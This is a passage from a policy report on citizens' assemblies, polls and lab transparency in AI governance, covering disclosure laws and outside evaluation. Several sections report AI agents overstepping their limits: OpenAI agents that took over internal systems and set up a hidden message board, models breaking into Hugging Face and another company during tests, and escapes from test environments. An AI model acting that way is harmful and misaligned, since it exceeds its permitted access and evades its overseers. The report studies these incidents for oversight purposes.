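Petit and Oleart, who observed the panel, call it "citizenwashing", meaning that it made existing policy look as if it came from the public. The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, which left little room to ask whether it should develop there at all. They repeatedly stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and Petit and Oleart saw no trade unions or critical digital-rights groups among them. When members seemed too negative about AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed their choice of speakers for the last weekend to restore what they saw as balance.

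That last detail is the most damaging, because the people who ran the panel had an opinion about what it should conclude. But Petit and Oleart overstate how closely the result followed official policy. The members contradicted the AI Act on deepfakes, proposed basic income as an option, and called monopolies in AI a danger to democracy. They also asked for a separate panel on economic power, because they had run out of time to form a full view. A panel that only repeated what the EU wanted would probably have left all this out.

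### Britain and Switzerland

Britain's People's Panel on AI was smaller and quicker. It met for a week in late 2023, during the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its members came from across England, questioned experts and attended public events alongside the summit. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, reports that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that included citizens. A government hosted the Belgian panel, but the campaign group Connected by Data organised this one, so ministers had no obligation to answer it.

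Switzerland's assembly, in November 2025, is the best documented of the recent ones. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. 734 answered, and 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers selected 40 in a draw weighted to correct for volunteers being more educated than other respondents. The members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on companies whose AI permanently destroys jobs.

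The members also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and development, and named EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, as one possible recipient. EPFL's AI centre had organised and partly funded the assembly, and its Marcel Salathé gave the main introductory talk. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel pushed. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, a university that may gain from a recommendation should let someone else brief the people who make it.

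Other countries may follow. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### A global dialogue

The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. It convened all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). That week, some of the researchers and campaigners involved published a proposal for a citizens' track, which would connect public deliberation in many countries to the UN's talks. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues for the track on both normative and instrumental grounds, saying that without one, AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash.

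In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a faster plan in three stages. First, chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could change or replace the earlier text. If AI develops too fast for the later stages, there would at least be a first draft.

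Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the models summarising their answers would belong to the companies under discussion. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Landemore replies that many respected constitutions began by excluding women and that later generations corrected them. But those generations had time to make corrections, and the plan includes its first stage because there may be no time now.

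### How deliberation changes opinions

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the beginning and end. The table shows average agreement or trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
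| People drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Trust in AI rose a great deal, but trust in the European institutions did not, although the Commission's vice-president had hoped it would. It is odd that participants became less worried about jobs, because they also wrote a text warning of unemployment and lost pay. They may have meant that good policy could prevent both.

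These changes are difficult to interpret because nobody gave the questionnaire to a similar group that did not take part. The members' opinions might have changed anyway between February and April, or the new speakers at the last weekend might have reassured them. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards, again without a comparison group.

A controlled experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, reported on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, gives firmer evidence. They surveyed participants and a control group before and after a deliberation about using AI in official decisions. Participants became more supportive overall once they had learned about concrete uses. The effect may not carry over to frontier models, because someone can reasonably feel better about an AI tool that sorts applications while becoming more worried about a system that escapes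 its developer's control.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used a similar design in October 2025. It compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and added a smaller pair of groups from Colorado. They discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Here too, the discussion covered the use of AI but not how fast companies develop it.

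### GM Nation, a debate held too late

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation, a national debate about whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Over six weeks, people attended around 675 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain.

Most of them had chosen to take part, so campaigners were probably over-represented. A survey of the general public that summer found much milder views, with 36% opposed to GM food, 13% in favour and many undecided. The organisers had expected this, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and then met again. They came to see more possible benefits, especially in medicine, but their worries about the risks hardened. Organisers therefore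 can't assume that a dialogue will make people approve of a technology, and it may do the opposite.

The debate was poorly timed. Companies had developed the crops years earlier, and large farm trials had been running since 1999. The government published its scientific review three days after the debate closed, and the results of the farm trials came out in October, so people had to discuss the crops without this evidence. The debate was also separate from the decision. Under European law, ministers had to judge each crop on evidence of harm to health or the environment. They could not reject all GM crops because the public disliked who would profit from them, which was one of the most common complaints.

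In March 2004 the government announced it saw no scientific case for a general ban on GM crops, and approved one type of maize with conditions. Many participants felt that ministers had ignored them. Bayer, which had developed the maize, gave up within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and there was no commercial GM harvest in the following years. Opponents got much of what they wanted, but probably more because supermarkets were reluctant to sell GM food than because of the debate.

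In Britain's later dialogue on mitochondrial disease, by contrast, moral worries could still affect the rules. A debate about the share of a lab's spending that goes to safety would resemble GM Nation if it began after the lab had bought its chips, signed its contracts and planned its next model. It would have a better chance of influencing the decision if the lab or a government started it before setting the budget and had the legal power to act on moral and social concerns as well as proof of harm.

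### Polls, a petition and ballots

Polls about slowing AI reach many more people than assemblies do. In 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all, while 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules and chose the questions, but the majorities are so large that wording alone probably doesn't explain them.

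It is less clear how much people would give up for a slowdown. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and few polls mention a delayed medicine or a lead lost to China. Like the mothers in Arnstein's example, respondents answer without a full list of options. Assembly members can study the options, but there are too few of them to estimate public opinion precisely. If 40 randomly chosen people split evenly, the margin of error for the population is about 15 percentage points in either direction.

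The gap matters for the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people soon signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives the public a much larger role than Bengio and Hinton's earlier call to spend a third of research budgets on safety, which did not require public support.

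The signers did not define buy-in. A poll could measure it cheaply, but a majority might disappear after a week of frightening news. An assembly could reach a considered judgement, but it would have too few members to speak for a country. Ireland combined deliberation with a national vote when it considered abortion. A citizens' assembly recommended reform in 2017, and 66% of voters approved a change to the constitution the following year. This would be harder for superintelligence because the risks cross borders and no electorate includes everyone exposed to them.

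On 3 November 2026, some Americans got a binding vote on AI infrastructure. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures about data centres in ten states. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

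These votes are better evidence of commitment than a poll, because a town that turns away a data centre may also lose jobs and tax revenue. But opponents campaigned mainly on electricity bills, water and air pollution, so many voters could have been happy with fast AI development as long as it happened somewhere else. A local ban is also an imprecise way to address safety concerns. If enough towns refuse data centres, labs will have less compute for everything. They could cut safety research first because it brings in less revenue, which might reduce its share of spending.

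### The question no panel has had

None of the three AI assemblies considered how to divide funding between safety and capability research, and no other citizens' panel is known to have done so. The Belgian members came closest when they asked what resources Europe should put into AI and where the money should come from. They wanted more money for AI development, as well as funding to detect deepfakes and defend against cyberattacks. The Swiss members wanted social and ethical research on AI as well as technical research, but did not suggest how to divide the funding.

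In the Swiss survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the assembly's preamble called for limits on AI systems' power to decide for themselves. Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals asked for research on how to keep such systems under control. The organisers had let members choose their own themes. This protects members from a biased agenda, but makes them unlikely to pick a question they have never heard of.

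An assembly could compare specific budgets, such as keeping safety at 6% of a lab's research compute, raising it to 15%, or raising it to a third. In Gan's model, the increase to a third would slow capability research at a lab like Anthropic by about 16%. Experts who disagree about the benefits could explain why, and members could say how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk. If nobody could estimate that reduction, members could recommend a smaller increase and a date to review the results.

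A citizens' assembly would cost little for a frontier lab. GM Nation had a budget of about £500,000, which, even adjusted for two decades of inflation, is less than Anthropic spent on compute per hour in the first half of 2026. It would be harder to find someone who will promise beforehand to adopt the recommendations or explain publicly why not. Members would also need to trust the figures they are given, nearly all of which currently come from the labs.

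## Opening the labs to outside view

Regulators and investors depend on the labs' own figures as much as a citizens' assembly would. Anyone with a say in a lab's budget needs those figures, and everyone else can at least use them to pressure the lab.

### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders would first need to know what share of a lab's spending goes to safety research, what total that share is based on, and what the lab counts as safety research. They would also need to know what the lab does when that research finds a problem, because the share doesn't show whether the lab delays a flawed model or releases it on schedule.

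In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) drew up a longer list of what labs should disclose, mainly to help outsiders follow how far AI is taking over AI research. It wants labs to publish how well their models do research tasks, how often people check the work of AI agents, and how far the models used inside a company are ahead of those on sale. It also wants each company to report how it divides its compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers. Labs currently publish most of this in a limited way or not at all.

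IFP's suggested breakdown has no line for safety, so a lab could publish all of it without revealing what share goes to safety. Publishing it would still give outsiders a research total to compare safety spending with.

### What they can see now

The most capable models are now among the least transparent, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly review of the field. This finding draws on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so it is not independent of that index.

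The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and sell their main model. A company earned a point for each question it answered well enough in public. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results.

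| Company | Score out of 100 | Share of the nine compute questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% |
| Google | 41 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% |
| xAI | 14 | 11% |

The five frontier labs in the table average 33, compared with 41 for all 13 companies. Who a company sells to may matter as well as how capable its models are. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Midjourney, which makes an image generator for consumers, scored as low as xAI.

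One of the compute questions is how a company divides its compute among the teams that build and release its model. IBM, DeepSeek and a smaller company called Writer answered it. But a company can get full marks without revealing what share goes to safety. IBM put the cost of one small model at $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data and $2 million each on trial settings, the final pretraining run, and later training and experiments. Some of that later training may have been safety work, but IBM's breakdown doesn't show how much.

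AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several of them stricter, so the size of the drop means little. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) includes a similar caution. Two other changes are better signs of a real decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

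### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both laws require these developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and a report on each frontier model's abilities and risks. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. Companies can comply by signing a code of practice written by independent experts, or they can show compliance another way.

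| Rule | What the public can read | What goes to officials | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Reports of serious incidents | Passed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
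| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | Mainly a summary of each model's training data | Technical documentation and risk reports | In force, with penalties possible since August |

None of these rules makes a lab publish what it spends on safety or how much compute safety research gets. The EU code comes closest, because it calls for companies to give the people who manage serious risks enough money and compute. But it sets no amount, and the public does not see what companies provide. Wan and colleagues note that the code encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation but cannot require it, because the AI Act itself requires little public disclosure. By late 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had refused.

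A safety framework describes what a company intends to do about dangerous models, so a lab could halve its safety research and still comply if it ran the tests it had promised. The rules on incidents also have gaps. IFP points out that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 20% compute pledge came from anonymous staff, some of whom feared losing their shares. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It probably wouldn't protect someone who revealed only that a safety team had received much less compute than the company had promised.

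*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has passed a law of this kind. Anthropic supported the state laws but now argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments should be able to block dangerous models.

### The fight over state laws

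So far, no federal statute overrides the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order from the Trump administration that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

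The administration has had some success without a statute. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's senate to oppose a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Republican had written the bill and a state House committee had passed it without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

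The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. It would extend public safety frameworks to decisions about using models inside a company. Developers would also send the Commerce Department confidential reports on the risks of internal use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The original text barred states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, which might have stopped a state from making labs publish their safety share. In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

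Technology companies want a single national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads one of their trade groups, argues that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most. That is a fair concern about AI laws in general, but a weak argument against disclosure laws for frontier labs. The FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill cover only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and few small businesses could afford to train one.

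Federal oversight can also be secret. In the summer of 2026 the White House finished a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and showed the rules only to the companies taking part. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that both supporters and opponents of regulation objected. Neil Chilson, a sceptic of regulation at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might need to keep the tests secret, but saw no reason to hide how the scheme works.

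### What labs disclose by choice

When Anthropic published its safety share in September 2026, it also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude did at least large parts under close direction. Anthropic found no area of the research it measured in which Claude worked entirely alone.

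Anthropic also proposed measuring how closely people supervise AI agents by tracking the share of the agents' activity that the company monitors, the time before someone reviews it, and how often it triggers an alarm. These measures would reveal a weakness that a safety share can't, since a lab could spend generously on safety research while nobody checked what its agents were doing.

OpenAI has disclosed several cases of unexpected behaviour by its models. At a security conference in August 2026, it described how agents had taken over part of its internal computer systems several weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had set up a message board to talk to each other. Transformer reports that OpenAI discovered the takeover at the time but kept training and testing the models.

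Outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's priorities from that decision than from most percentages, but they heard about it only after the models had attacked another company. If OpenAI had disclosed the takeover when it happened, other researchers and officials could have asked why training was continuing.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators review how it develops its models, but how much they learn will depend on the terms. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, someone who works at METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's use of AI in research, describes an earlier attempt at outside review. METR sent questions to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

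Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what METR had to keep secret. For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss everything they had received. Once the companies had decided, METR could consult more people, who raised many points the small group had missed. For three weeks during a separate exercise inside one company, one METR employee could not tell even their own manager how it was going.

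Such terms would make it hard to investigate a lab's priorities. A company could reasonably answer that its safety research budget isn't directly relevant to whether a particular model is dangerous. An evaluator who wanted to check the budget would need an agreement that covered it from the start.

### Letting everyone see the research

The METR employee prefers a much more radical solution from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run the same experiments as a lab's own researchers. The main exceptions would be customers' data and the models' parameters, which would stay hidden from both researchers and the public.

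Outsiders would no longer have to guess in advance which facts mattered. They could check whether a lab was keeping to the spirit of a rule, and rival researchers would have the knowledge and the motive to point out when it wasn't. Likewise, if a lab counted an ordinary training run towards its safety share, its competitors could look at the code and object within days.

The employee admits that governments would have to force the companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Plan A makes this loss part of an agreement in which China opens its labs too, but no such agreement is close. Meanwhile, METR works on outside audits, a more limited alternative.

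IFP asks for much less. It wants labs to publish the information on its list voluntarily, and their employees to push for this. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require transparency only about risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how models should behave. A lab could therefore keep its compute breakdown secret without breaking any law. Voluntary disclosure seems unreliable when companies have become less willing to fill in the Transparency Index.

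IFP also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American agency that tests frontier models, write guidelines on managing rapid progress in AI. These would include how to divide resources between capability research and work on alignment and monitoring. IFP suggests that the agency take public input while writing them, which would let people outside the labs comment on the split.

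### OpenAI's blueprint

In June 2026 OpenAI published "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", a plan for federal law. It argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, and that society should make such choices democratically. Its three main proposals are that Congress should turn the state laws into a national law that overrides them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should test the most capable models before release, and the government should strengthen the country's defences against AI-assisted attacks.

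Under this plan, members of the public could read companies' safety frameworks, their reports on models and the findings of the government's tests. They could also vote, as Americans already can, for the politicians who write the rules. The plan includes no citizens' assembly or public dialogue, and the periodic checks on how far AI is speeding up its own development would go to the agency, not to the public. Apart from the vote, this is informing on Arnstein's ladder.

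Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan is positive about the transparency rules, which Congress could adopt quickly because California and the EU already have models to copy. But each company would write its own report and decide what to remove to protect security and trade secrets. The yearly audit would check whether the company had followed its own framework, but not whether it had removed too much. Khan suggests that companies file a complete version with a regulator, and that someone other than the company settle disputes over what to leave out.

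The government's testers would have no power to stop a release. If they missed the deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty, so testing would have the least effect when the agency was busiest. Khan also warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before the new system was ready. Although the agency would keep updating its standards, the plan doesn't mention the usual requirement to publish draft rules and invite comments. Khan sees open consultation as protection against companies gaining too much influence over the standards, which they would help develop. Consultation would also give the public its most direct say in the process between elections.

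Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would set duties to test and report, but companies would still choose what to build, when to release it and how much to spend on safety. OpenAI can fairly say that democracies normally make decisions through elected representatives, but its plan doesn't give those representatives these decisions. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block a dangerous release and require at least one independent evaluator to publish a review. Neither plan sets a share of spending for safety or requires companies to disclose theirs.

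### The costs of disclosure

Labs' most common objection is that rivals would copy their methods. This is a strong argument against publishing training code, but a weak one against publishing the share of resources that goes to safety, since knowing that the share is 6%, for example, wouldn't help a rival build a better model. The objection has some force against a detailed compute breakdown, because a sudden shift towards one kind of training could reveal where a lab expects its next gains. IFP thinks frontier companies in the United States and China already know most of the general technical information on its list, and it would let labs keep real breakthroughs secret.

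Published information could also help criminals. A full account of how a model escaped from its test environment might show others how to repeat the attack, so some details should go only to officials. Companies can still describe their precautions in general terms. In the Transparency Index, 8 of the 13 companies explained how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

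Some disclosure rules could discourage safety research. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason companies publish less about risks than about capabilities is that evidence of risk could help people sue them. If a company must publish every danger it finds, it has a reason to search less thoroughly. Rules that require companies to run tests as well as publish the results would reduce this problem, though a company could still choose easy tests.

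When disclosure is voluntary, it is harder to stop labs from publishing only favorable figures. If the share of a lab's compute used for safety had fallen, the lab could publish the share of its staff working on safety instead, and every number would be accurate. Labs would have less room to do this if they had to report the same measures every year.

### Has disclosure changed any decision?

Disclosure rules and indexes have changed what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its safety framework, matching a risk named in the EU code. Wan and colleagues report that their index led some companies to publish information about how they protect their models. These effects are real but small, and a company can improve a document without changing its spending.

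No lab is known to have changed its safety share because outsiders saw the figure. Anthropic moved more than 100 people from capability work to alignment and security by late November, about two months after publishing its 6% safety share. But Amodei had called for a slowdown before the figure came out, so the company may have planned the move anyway.

News of incidents has had more influence. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, government officials repeatedly questioned the company, and the case became a standard argument for new rules. Disclosure may also have helped other labs. When one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a test, the cause was reportedly the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's report gave Meta more reason to look for the fault, though Meta might have found it anyway.

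Congress may soon be able to demand figures that the labs have not volunteered. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. In 2024, five senators could only send OpenAI a letter asking what share of its compute went to safety research, and the reply quoted in the press gave no percentage. A committee with subpoena power could require the company to provide one.
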